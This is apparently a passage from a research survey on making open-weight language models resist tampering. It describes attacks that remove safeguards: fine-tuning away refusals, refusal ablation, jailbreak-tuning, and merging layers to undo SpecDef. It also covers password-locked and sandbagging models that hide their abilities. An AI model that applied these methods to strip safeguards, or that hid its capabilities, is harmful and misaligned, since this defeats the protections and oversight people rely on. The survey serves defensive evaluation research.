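Experiments have been a poor guide to how long defences last. Hossain and colleagues note that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of updates, but outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred. A proof could instead show that no attack of a given kind succeeds in fewer than some number of updates. So far, the proofs mostly rule out ways of getting such a guarantee, and an experiment accompanying one of them raises questions about why filtered models seemed so durable.

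### Recovery time and certificates

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, gave recovery time a formal definition. (Domenic Rosati also led the work on representation noising.) An attack $A$ specifies which weights the attacker trains, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates), the size of the steps and how the attacker draws examples. With $\theta_t$ for the weights after $t$ updates and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss on the harmful task, the recovery time is

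$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;A)=\min\{t:\ \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)]\le\epsilon\}$$

This is the first update at which the expected loss falls to a chosen threshold $\epsilon$.

A certificate is a guaranteed lower bound on that number. The developer measures some property $\gamma(\theta)$ of the released model and calculates a bound $B$ from it, such that

$$B(\gamma(\theta))\le\min_{A\in\mathfrak{A}}\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;A)$$

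for every attack in a stated family $\mathfrak{A}$. If $B$ is 5,000, no attack in the family reaches the threshold in fewer than 5,000 updates. A bound of one is worthless, because any model that starts above the threshold needs at least one update.

Rosati and colleagues prove that mutual information, used to measure how much harmful information a model contains, cannot alone guarantee that the model will take a long time to retrain, even though it seems reasonable to expect this of a model with none of the relevant information. Deeb and Roger used mutual information to define successful unlearning.

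### Same output, different speed

Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and outputs their product. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give 1, so nobody could distinguish them by their output. Now an attacker wants the output to be 2 and minimizes $\tfrac12(ab-2)^2$. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other one, so a small step of size $\eta$ changes the product by about

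$$\eta\,(a^2+b^2)\,(2-ab)$$

The sum of squares is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second, so the second moves about 50 times faster. With a step size of 0.01, one update takes the first pair from 1 to 1.02 and the second from 1 to almost exactly 2.

Language models contain many such products. Their attention layers decide which earlier tokens are relevant by multiplying the results of two sets of weights, so anyone can multiply one set by a constant and divide the other by it without changing what the model outputs. This takes one pass through those weights and no training. A certificate based on information gives all these versions the same bound, so the bound can't exceed the recovery time of the version that recovers fastest.

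Rosati and colleagues use a one-weight example to show that a model without harmful information can still be quick to attack. The weight $a$ multiplies an input that is either 1 or −1, and the attacker wants the output to equal the input. The developer releases the model with $a=0$, so it always outputs 0 and reveals nothing about the right answer. The loss is $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$ and its gradient at zero is −1, so one update with step size 1 completes the attack. A certificate that covers all models and depends only on information therefore cannot guarantee that an attack will take more than one update.

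The proof shows that a guarantee needs some assumption about large language models beyond their lack of harmful information. It doesn't show that all models without such information are quick to retrain. In a variant with two weights, where the output is $ab$ times the input, both (0, 1) and (0, 0) contain no information. One update is enough to retrain the model from (0, 1), but at (0, 0) the gradient is zero, so the attack never changes the weights.

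An experiment on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, shows a similar effect after actual unlearning. The researchers made the model unlearn the distinction between two categories of news. It needed 280 updates to relearn the distinction, but only 25 after they rescaled its attention weights, which left its outputs unchanged. This comparison comes from a single run. A pretrained copy that had not been trained on the news categories learned the distinction in about 75 updates, while a model with random weights needed more than 1,000. General language ability may therefore help an attacker a great deal even when the model lacks specific knowledge.

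### The order of the training examples

Reordering the same examples can also change the recovery time without changing the amount of information. For example, a model might have one weight, which starts at 0, and five training examples. One is harmful and has the label 1 or −1, chosen at random; the other four are safe and have the label 0. With a step size of 0.5, each update moves the weight halfway to the label of the current example. The table assumes the harmful label is 1.

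| Position of the harmful example | Weight after each update | Distance from 1 at release | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 updates |
| First | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.063, 0.031 | 0.969 | 19 updates |
| Left out | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 19 updates |

The attacker trains on the harmful example with a step size of 0.1, so each update removes a tenth of the remaining distance. The loss is half the squared distance. If it starts at $\ell_0$, the recovery time for a threshold of 0.01 is

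$$\tau=\left\lceil\frac{\log(\ell_0/0.01)}{-2\log 0.9}\right\rceil$$

When the harmful example came last in training, the starting loss is 0.125 and the result is 11.99, which rounds up to 12 updates. When it came first, the starting loss is 0.469 and the result is 18.3, which rounds up to 19. The two models contain the same information, because the sign of the weight gives the harmful label exactly in both cases. Leaving the example out removes that information completely but gives the developer no advantage over training on it first.

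The researchers tested whether order matters in a language model by moving a fixed block of training to different points in the training of Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters. Recovery tended to be faster when the block came later, and for one of the two tasks it was much faster when the block came near the end. The researchers did not measure the information in these models, so only the one-weight example shows that the information can stay the same.

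### A challenge to "Deep Ignorance"

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, describes training data curation as a state-of-the-art way to make open-weight models resist tampering, and gives the durability of the filtered "Deep Ignorance" models as its example. Rosati and colleagues tested whether that durability depends on how the weights are scaled. They rescaled the attention weights of the strongly filtered model and the unfiltered one, then fine-tuned all the weights of each on 1,173 of the WMDP biology questions and held out another 100 for testing. One pass through the training questions took 293 updates.

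| Model | Training accuracy after 293 updates | Held-out accuracy | Updates to reach 60% training accuracy (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling made the filtered model match the unfiltered one in training accuracy, and it could also make the unfiltered model slower than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the published tamper resistance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", and that filtering may give little or no resistance once scaling is accounted for.

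The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It covers three runs per model with one optimizer, one learning rate (the step size) and one budget. The rescaled filtered model still scored six points lower than the unfiltered one on held-out questions, which are a better test than the training questions because a model can memorize those. There were only 100 held-out questions, though, so both that gap and the nine-point gain from rescaling are imprecise. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions can also teach a model to exploit patterns in the questions. For example, always choosing the longest answer would score about as high as the filtered model did without rescaling.

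The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers sped up the filtered model and slowed down the unfiltered one, but never tried to speed up the unfiltered one. By their own reasoning, an attacker would use the fastest version of each, and the gap might then reappear. The fixed learning rate is a related problem, since tuning it separately for each of the four models in the table could change their ranking. In another of their experiments, rescaling part of a model raised its median recovery time from one update to 306, and some versions did not recover within 500, but adjusting the learning rate would have cancelled the difference exactly.

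This result weakens the case for treating a large number of updates as a sign that the knowledge is absent. It does not address O'Brien and colleagues' point that finding suitable hazardous material may be the larger obstacle, because the attacker in this test already had suitable questions to train on.

Rosati and colleagues are more cautious in their own discussion, where they describe the result as a limit on certification, not on the usefulness of filtering or unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

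An earlier test by the same group, reported in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, February 2026), gives filtering some support. It measured how many fine-tuning updates defended models needed, at several learning rates, to score above 60% on the WMDP biology questions. At the highest rate, the filtered "Deep Ignorance" model took about 126 updates, compared with 66 for TAR and 23 for RMU. At a third of that rate, the filtered model was still at 47.6% after 510 updates. But the other defences were applied to Llama-3.1-8B, which needed only ten updates at the highest rate when undefended, so part of the filtered model's advantage may come from starting with a weaker model.

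### Slowing the attack down on purpose

The February paper develops the idea that if two models with the same outputs can learn at different speeds, a developer could release the slower one. In the two-weight example, (10, 0.1) learned quickly with a step size of 0.01. With a step size of 0.1, the first update overshoots the target of 2 and lands at 11, and the second lands at about −71. The attacker has to take smaller steps to avoid this. In a large network, if the loss curves steeply along a few directions, the attacker must take tiny steps along every direction.

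For the best standard method that uses only gradients, the number of updates needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}}-1$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the released weights, $\theta_*$ is the weights the attacker is heading for, and $L$ limits how sharply the gradient can change. Raising $L$ by a factor of 10,000 multiplies the figure by about 100. The formula assumes a smooth loss that is bowl-shaped around the starting point. It also describes the worst case for the attacker, so a larger $L$ doesn't prove that every attack will be slower.

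Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on the steepest curvature of the loss. The bound grows with the largest singular value of a weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch an input. Their defence, SpecDef, therefore greatly increases this value in some matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect, so the outputs stay the same. Applying it to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b takes under 15 seconds.

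In a Llama-3.1-8B model that had already undergone unlearning, multiplying the largest singular values of five layers by 10,000 made the biology attack ruin the model at all five learning rates tested. General ability scores changed by no more than about a point, even with much larger multipliers. Optimizers that take curvature into account also failed when the multiplier was large enough. A small multiplier could instead help the attacker, just as the steeper pair of weights learned faster at a small step size.

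SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which removes one of the main reasons people download open-weight models. The February paper suggests limiting the effect to particular kinds of data. Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues worked on this problem in *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety* (July 2026). According to the group's October paper, the guarantees from this line of work hold under specified assumptions about the attack.

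A determined attacker can also undo SpecDef, most simply by merging the inserted layers back into their neighbours. A developer might find a way to disguise those layers, but Rosati and colleagues prove a more general limit. They assume that the inputs are bounded and that everything in the network apart from the weight matrices responds smoothly. Under those assumptions, a developer who wants to raise the curvature without limit has to do it through the weight matrices. An attacker can then replace each steep matrix with $k$ gentler ones. If $M$ is the largest singular value in a network of $n$ layers, adding at most $(k-1)n$ layers brings it down to

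$$M^{1/k}$$

With $k=3$, for instance, a value of one million falls to 100. The developer can keep raising $M$, but each tenfold increase requires only a modest amount of extra computing from the attacker.

In a test on a model with 360 million parameters and SpecDef in every layer, the attacker had to make the model four to ten times larger, depending on the strength of the defence. In the most demanding case, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per update from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. That might deter someone with little skill or money. Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend such methods against accidental tampering and rule them out as security against motivated attackers.

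*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theory of accidental tampering. It argues that harmless fine-tuning can start out in directions that don't affect safety, but that curvature gradually bends its path towards directions that do. According to its scaling law, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so training for twice as long does 16 times as much damage. A developer who checks a model early in fine-tuning could therefore find almost nothing wrong shortly before its safeguards fail. The law predicts how damage builds up, but it doesn't give a minimum time that a safeguard will last.

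### What a guarantee would have to specify

A usable certificate has to specify which changes the attacker may make to the model before training starts. If the attacker may rescale the weights or add layers, the bound has to hold for the fastest-training version they can produce, and the work of producing it should count. A bound that counts only updates would miss most of the work of defeating SpecDef, because the attack enlarges the model and so makes each update slower.

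How long a safeguard lasts also depends on the attacker's training choices. Glarou and Jaggi let their attacker use whichever learning rate and schedule worked fastest against each model. Even against this attacker, adding suppression to filtering raised the amount of medical text needed for recovery about twentyfold, from 0.10 to 2.09 million tokens. These measurements are not guarantees, but they show the effort an attack takes better than a test at a single fixed setting would. They also depend on what counts as recovery. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered one. Even well past that point, the suppressed model did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone.

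A certificate should also specify what data the attacker has and whether its guarantee covers attacks that involve no training. Kuo and colleagues broke defences against fine-tuning without any training updates, so even a correct bound on recovery time would not have protected those models.

Guarantees are easier to prove if the attacker can't change every weight. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes releasing most of a model openly while freezing or encrypting a small part that is critical to safety, and its analysis assumes that the attacker trains only the exposed weights. Rosati and colleagues likewise suggest encryption and secure hardware as routes to stronger guarantees. Such a guarantee would depend on whatever protects the weights as well as on the model, and the developer would have to make the model less open.

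## Red-teaming by tampering and how far its results can be trusted

Without a certificate, testers have to try attacks, and the worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. Tests that use only prompts give a weak bound because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are far more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. They propose that testers also change the model's weights or activations, much as engineers design a building for several times the load they expect. Open-weight models need such tests because attackers can make the same changes. The results are also informative about closed models, whose weights are private.

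### Eight unlearning methods and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology. They saved eight versions of the model from each method and added a published TAR model, for a total of 65. They ran eleven attacks on each model. Five changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model by disturbing its activations, deleting some of its weights, or fine-tuning it on biology papers or harmless text. Each attack had to use the same change for every test question, so that it couldn't succeed by forcing a particular answer.

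To compare the methods before any attack, they calculated

$$\text{unlearning score}=\frac{\text{hazardous accuracy lost}-\text{usefulness lost}}{\text{original hazardous accuracy}-\text{accuracy from guessing}}$$

A method scores 1 if it reduces hazardous knowledge to the level of guessing and does no other damage. RMU, for example, lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 70% to 26% and reduced average usefulness by 6 points, so its score is (0.44 − 0.06) / 0.45 = 0.84. TAR lowered biology accuracy almost as much but cut usefulness by 38 points, so it scores 0.09. The table shows the best version of each method.

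| Method | Unlearning score | Hazardous biology, no attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Representation noising | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.73 | 32% | 39% | 64% |
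| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering brought back nearly all the hazardous knowledge in the circuit-breaker model, although testing with prompts alone would have suggested that the knowledge was almost gone. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 updates and 128 examples, and against six of the eight methods, a single update based on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points. This again suggests that unlearning had left the knowledge in the weights. Only TAR resisted well, but Che and colleagues found that the TAR models often struggled to write fluently.

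### Predicting how prompt attacks will do

For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much hazardous knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning therefore gave a conservative estimate that usually overstated what prompts could achieve. Che and colleagues then tried a prompt attack from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The attack was proprietary, and most of the team could not see it. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

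Milder tampering better predicted which models would be most vulnerable to prompt attacks. Models that regained more knowledge after some of their weights were deleted, or after fine-tuning on harmless text, also tended to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks. When Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict a model's worst result under any prompt attack, the correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when the four included tampering. Three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked, which suggests that many of them exploit similar weaknesses.

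This makes tampering useful for a company that never releases its weights. If the company fine-tunes its own model and a dangerous ability doesn't appear, a user with only prompts is unlikely to find it. Casper (2025), in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, argues that resistance to fine-tuning on a few examples could support a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for a closed model. For an open-weight model, he thinks it could support only the weaker claim that the model is probably no worse than the available alternatives. He wrote that the best resistance at the time was to fine-tuning on dozens of examples, so not many models could have passed.

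The evidence for prediction is narrower than 64 out of 65 suggests, because the 65 models are not independent. All of them descend from one Llama model, and most are successive versions from the same eight training runs. In a second experiment, on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning attacks again tended to succeed more often than prompt attacks, but there were too few models to show a reliable correlation between the two. A conservative estimate from fine-tuning can also be far too pessimistic about a closed model. Fine-tuning attacks reached a 66% success rate on the circuit-breaker model, while no prompt attack exceeded 28%.

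### Testing the test with hidden abilities

Using fine-tuning this way assumes that it reveals abilities the model already has. To check this, researchers need a model whose hidden abilities they know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by training them to answer well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

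On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each one carries less information. Training on one subject also unlocked others, even when each had its own password. Without demonstrations, the researchers could reward the model's correct attempts instead. This often worked for programming but did poorly in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

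Good demonstrations matter because a model can learn to copy a poor demonstrator. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned password-locked models on answers from a weaker model, performance rose above the weaker model's level but often stayed well below what the password unlocked. A company that tests a model by fine-tuning it on an older model's answers could therefore underestimate its abilities. The same problem arises if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of anyone who could write the demonstrations.

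In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on models that a separate team had trained to hide their abilities as well as possible. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every model. Training on tasks where the models hid nothing did not work, and Greenblatt and colleagues had found little benefit from training on subjects outside the lock. A tester therefore seems to need at least one good example of the hidden task itself, which may be hard to obtain if the task is dangerous.

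A password lock may also be easier to remove than a natural obstacle. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later by fine-tuning. Their experiments did not cover developers who hide an ability and then add a defence against fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) partly covers this case by adding circuit breakers to a password-locked model, so that the model's activations as well as its answers differ without the password.

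### TamperBench

TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, measured how far an attacker could raise a model's harm score while keeping the model useful. It ran nine attacks on 21 models of up to eight billion parameters. Six attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful material, and three of those used "jailbreak-tuning", which combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak. Two attacks fine-tuned on harmless data to imitate accidental damage to the safeguards, and one perturbed the model's internal representations while it ran. For each pair of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings, for a total of 7,560 trials. Among the trials in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its ability, the search kept the one with the highest harm score on StrongREJECT.

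The undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90 under their worst attack, and every model reached at least 0.74. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models, averaging 0.84. But the two ordinary kinds of harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.81 and 0.82, so an attacker gains little from the more elaborate method. Larger size did not make models more resistant either. In a smaller search with one of these attacks, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

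Some differences in scores between models reflect the quality of their answers rather than their resistance to tampering. After tampering, the chat versions of Llama 3 scored slightly higher than the versions without chat training because they gave better answers to harmful requests, although both refused about equally often. In the Qwen3 family, by contrast, chat training slightly lowered the scores.

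Among the five models with published defences, TAR had the clearest effect. It lowered the worst-case harm score by 0.12 compared with undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was only about 0.18, against 0.45 for the undefended model. About eight percentage points of that loss came from not following the required answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. The low score also helps the attacker, because the limit on lost ability is relative to the defended model's own score. An attacked TAR model only has to stay above about 0.16, which is not far above the 0.10 expected from guessing.

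Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, to three models. Two of the defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, no better than guessing. After malicious attacks, these models still averaged at least 0.70 on StrongREJECT. Answer format may again explain part of the drop, but a model that does so badly on general knowledge is unlikely to give reliable help with a difficult crime. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, which a model can apparently write without knowing much.

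Some defences helped against a weaker attacker, who was limited to 64 updates on data that was 2% harmful. Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of a defence called Booster, which then lowered the harm score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama-3-8B base model. A version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the full-strength attack, the same defended models all scored at least 0.82. The weaker attack reasonably represents a user whose data happens to contain some harmful text, so these defences might be worth having against accidents.

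The benchmark's conclusions changed within months. Hossain and colleagues named Triplet as a leading defence in their abstract of February 2026. In the abstract of the version for a conference that August, they didn't mention it and wrote that current defences "largely fail to withstand attack sweeps".

### Measuring the whole course of an attack

TamperBench measures a model after the attack has finished. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, argue that this treats a safeguard that fails after 50 updates the same as one that lasts 400. They fine-tune a model for 500 updates and test it every 100. Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Their measure, the tamper resistance integral, multiplies the two at each point and adds up the products over the attack. Averaged over the $T$ updates, as the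 published scores appear to be, it is

$$\text{TRI}=\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \text{safety}(t)\times\text{capability}(t)\,dt$$

Suppose models A and B both start with a safety score of 0.7 and end with 0.3, while their capability score stays at 0.6. The product of the two scores falls from 0.42 to 0.18 for both models, but A's safeguard fails only in the last 100 updates, while B's fails in the first 100. Model C has a safety score of 0.75 throughout but a capability score of only 0.2.

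| Updates | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | Average over the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Model C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

(The average gives the first and last values half weight because each belongs to only one interval.) A and B would score equally on a test at the end, and C would score highest on a test of safety alone. A is well ahead on the integral, and C is last.

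Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models under four attacks. TAR came last with a score of 0.145, although the paper's text gives 0.161. Its average safety was 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly. Guessing would get 25% right, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

The measure doesn't reliably distinguish models that resist tampering from models that lack the relevant knowledge. A model that never learned much biology scores well on safety from the start, whether or not its safeguards resist tampering. Phi-3-mini, a small model with no special defence against tampering, got the highest score, 0.358. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully chosen training data may explain this, which would make the result an effect of data filtering, but they didn't test the explanation.

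Small differences in the ranking mean little. A Llama model with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, just 0.005 more than an undefended Llama. Halving the number of examples in each update changed the undefended model's score by 0.022, over four times as much. Dahlgren and Muhamed call the ranking robust because the scores of all eleven models span a much wider range. The ranking is robust in separating TAR from the others, but it doesn't show that latent adversarial training helped, especially since the two Llamas come from slightly different releases.

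### Attacks without training, and the number of tries

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tests three quite different models against attacks that need no training: the ordinary Qwen3.5-9B, a model with safety measures built into its pretraining, and a small Llama with a self-destructive defence. The attacks either gave the model malicious standing instructions and the opening of an answer, or ablated refusal. They substantially raised the rate of harmful answers. The paper recommends that developers test models against tampering with prompts, internal representations and weights before release.

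The number of attempts matters as much as the kind of attack. Kuo and colleagues measured how much less successful an attacker is when trying only some of the 96 versions of their refusal ablation. The table shows the share of harmful requests that a SEAM-defended model answered under at least one of the versions tried.

| Versions tried | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at random | 4% | 4% | 5% |
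| 20 at random | 39% | 49% | 56% |
| 1 that worked best on other requests | 58% | 84% | 8% |
| 5 that worked best on other requests | 69% | 95% | 90% |
| All 96 | 73% | 96% | 93% |

A tester who tried one random version would have reported that SEAM resists ablation almost completely, but an attacker who had put some effort into finding good versions beforehand would have needed only five versions. The HarmBench column also shows that even a well-chosen single attempt can be misleading.

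### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Most of these tests use small models and a modest budget. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to find out what a better-resourced attacker could do with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b before its release in 2025. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but could not train an equally good model from scratch. They used the reinforcement learning methods that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

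They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without harming its general ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. The two stages distinguish the model's willingness to help from its ability to help, which a harm score tends to merge.

In biology, the fine-tuned model improved a lot, mostly because it no longer refused and could browse the web. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned one beat the expert baseline. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training on that task. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored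 about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, when R1 could also browse.

Tampering hardly changed the hacking results. The original model had never refused the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and its failures came mostly from poor time management and trouble with its tools. No version solved any of the simulated network attacks without hints. These results become outdated quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from October 2026, solved most of its developer's exploit tasks, though that test is not directly comparable.

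Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added little to the risk from existing open-weight models. They caution that they underestimated what the rival models could do, because they did not fine-tune them. They also warn that if each developer only checks whether its model is much more dangerous than the last one, a series of small steps could lead to a dangerous model without any single release looking like the cause.

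The tests also provide evidence about data filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets, but had not made the same cut for its closed model o4-mini. After the researchers removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the cut had apparently made little difference. A model can usually still learn a fact that appears in many documents after half of them are removed, so this result doesn't contradict what O'Brien and colleagues found with much stricter filtering. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text, but they did not try it, and they list not restoring the filtered documents as one reason their tests could have underestimated the model.

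METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, checked the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine of them. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out eight and partly addressed a ninth, which asked for clear criteria for when a model counts as highly dangerous. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance but did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore see the test scores but not what score would have stopped the release.

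The review was also narrow. METR could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR was not asked to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights.

### What a failed attack shows, and how to count its cost

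One successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but a failed attack shows only that one set of choices did not work. Failed attacks become stronger evidence only as testers try more kinds of attack with more settings. TAR's developers ran dozens of attacks, and outside testers still broke it with small changes. OpenAI's failure to make gpt-oss a good hacker is more informative than most, because the team had an unusually large budget and tried several other methods, none of which gained more than four percentage points. But the team used simple tools and only 264 training exercises, and it lists both among the study's limitations.

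How much a failure means also depends on the resources the testers allowed the attacker, which they measure in different units. Updates are the most common unit but the hardest to compare, because the amount of data in each one varies. Che and colleagues' single-update attack used 64 examples, while an update in TamperTest uses eight, so that single update may involve as much data as eight TamperTest updates. Counting tokens of training text avoids this problem, but a useful count would separate harmless text from hazardous text, because hazardous text is harder to get.

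The size of an attack is easier to compare with real attackers' resources when it is expressed in money. The longest attack on the filtered "Deep Ignorance" models took two GPUs about 17 hours, or 34 GPU-hours, which would cost $170 at $5 per GPU-hour. OpenAI assumed an attacker could spend a million dollars or more, which at the same price would buy at least 200,000 GPU-hours, nearly 6,000 times as much. A defence that survives the smaller attack has faced only a tiny part of what a well-funded group could attempt. This comparison covers only computing, and leaves out the expertise and data an attacker also needs.

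When testers estimate the resources an attack needs, they also have to decide whether to include the search for an attack that works. In TamperBench, each reported score is the best of 40 trials, and the first attacker would have to run the other 39 as well. Later attackers can copy the winning settings and run only one. Once someone shares the altered weights, everyone else only needs to download them.

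## Auditing a model for signs that it has been altered

A company that downloads a model, or is about to deploy a customer's fine-tuned copy, may not know whether somebody has weakened its safeguards. It can ask an auditor whether the model has changed, what the change does, or whether the model is free of harmful changes, and each question needs different evidence. Anyone with a trusted copy of the original can check for changes by comparing cryptographic hashes, short codes that almost certainly differ if even one weight does. But *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) points out that hashes also differ after harmless changes, such as converting the file to another format or rounding the weights to save memory. The auditor has to investigate how the model behaves to find out what a change does. Nobody can yet show that a large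 language model is free of harmful changes, because that would require ruling out every possible one, including a change that appears only when a request contains a secret phrase.

### What different kinds of access allow

How far an auditor gets depends on what the developer or owner hands over. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds of access:

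| Access | What the auditor has | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and answers | Run test sets and search for prompts that cause failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Use that information to guide the search |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune | Run stronger attacks, study the internals and bring out hidden abilities, as in a tampering evaluation |
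| Outside-the-box | Training data, documentation, internal test results, older versions of the weights | Design better tests and trace a fault to its source |

Their main argument is that queries can show that a model has a fault but not that it has none. For example, an auditor might query a model to check whether it adapts its answers to a user's politics, and find no examples. Finding that no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal would be stronger evidence that the model treats both alike. But evidence from activations can also mislead, as Łucki and colleagues found with a model that had undergone unlearning.

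*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least the ability to query the system. Queries show how the system behaves in practice, and they avoid some of the risks of stronger access, such as auditors leaking the weights. Casper, Kolt and colleagues think developers can manage that risk by letting auditors run their analyses through an interface that doesn't release the weights, or by having them work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. The weights of an open-weight model are already public, but an auditor of an altered copy usually doesn't have the data used to alter it.

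### An auditing agent for fine-tuning services

A company that fine-tunes models for customers is well placed to audit them, because it holds the customer's data, the original model and the new one, and can refuse to deploy the result. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested whether an AI agent could do this auditing. They used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, with instructions and tools but no special training.

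The agent can read training examples one at a time or get a summary of the whole dataset. It can also write code, and it can give both models the same prompt and compare their answers. It can run the 330 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiments, as they are or adapted to the attack it suspects. Adapting them matters because many of the altered models look fairly safe until someone phrases a request the way the attacker did in training. The agent chooses its own steps, stops when it thinks it has enough evidence, and gives a risk score from 0 to 10 with its reasons. The company sets a threshold and treats any job that scores at or above it as an attack.

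Egler and colleagues used OpenAI's service to reproduce eight published attacks on GPT models:

- two that made the model drop its guard under particular standing instructions
- two that hid harmful content in a code the model had learned
- one in which only 1% of the examples belonged to the attack
- one that trained the model on insecure program code, which can cause misbehaviour well beyond programming
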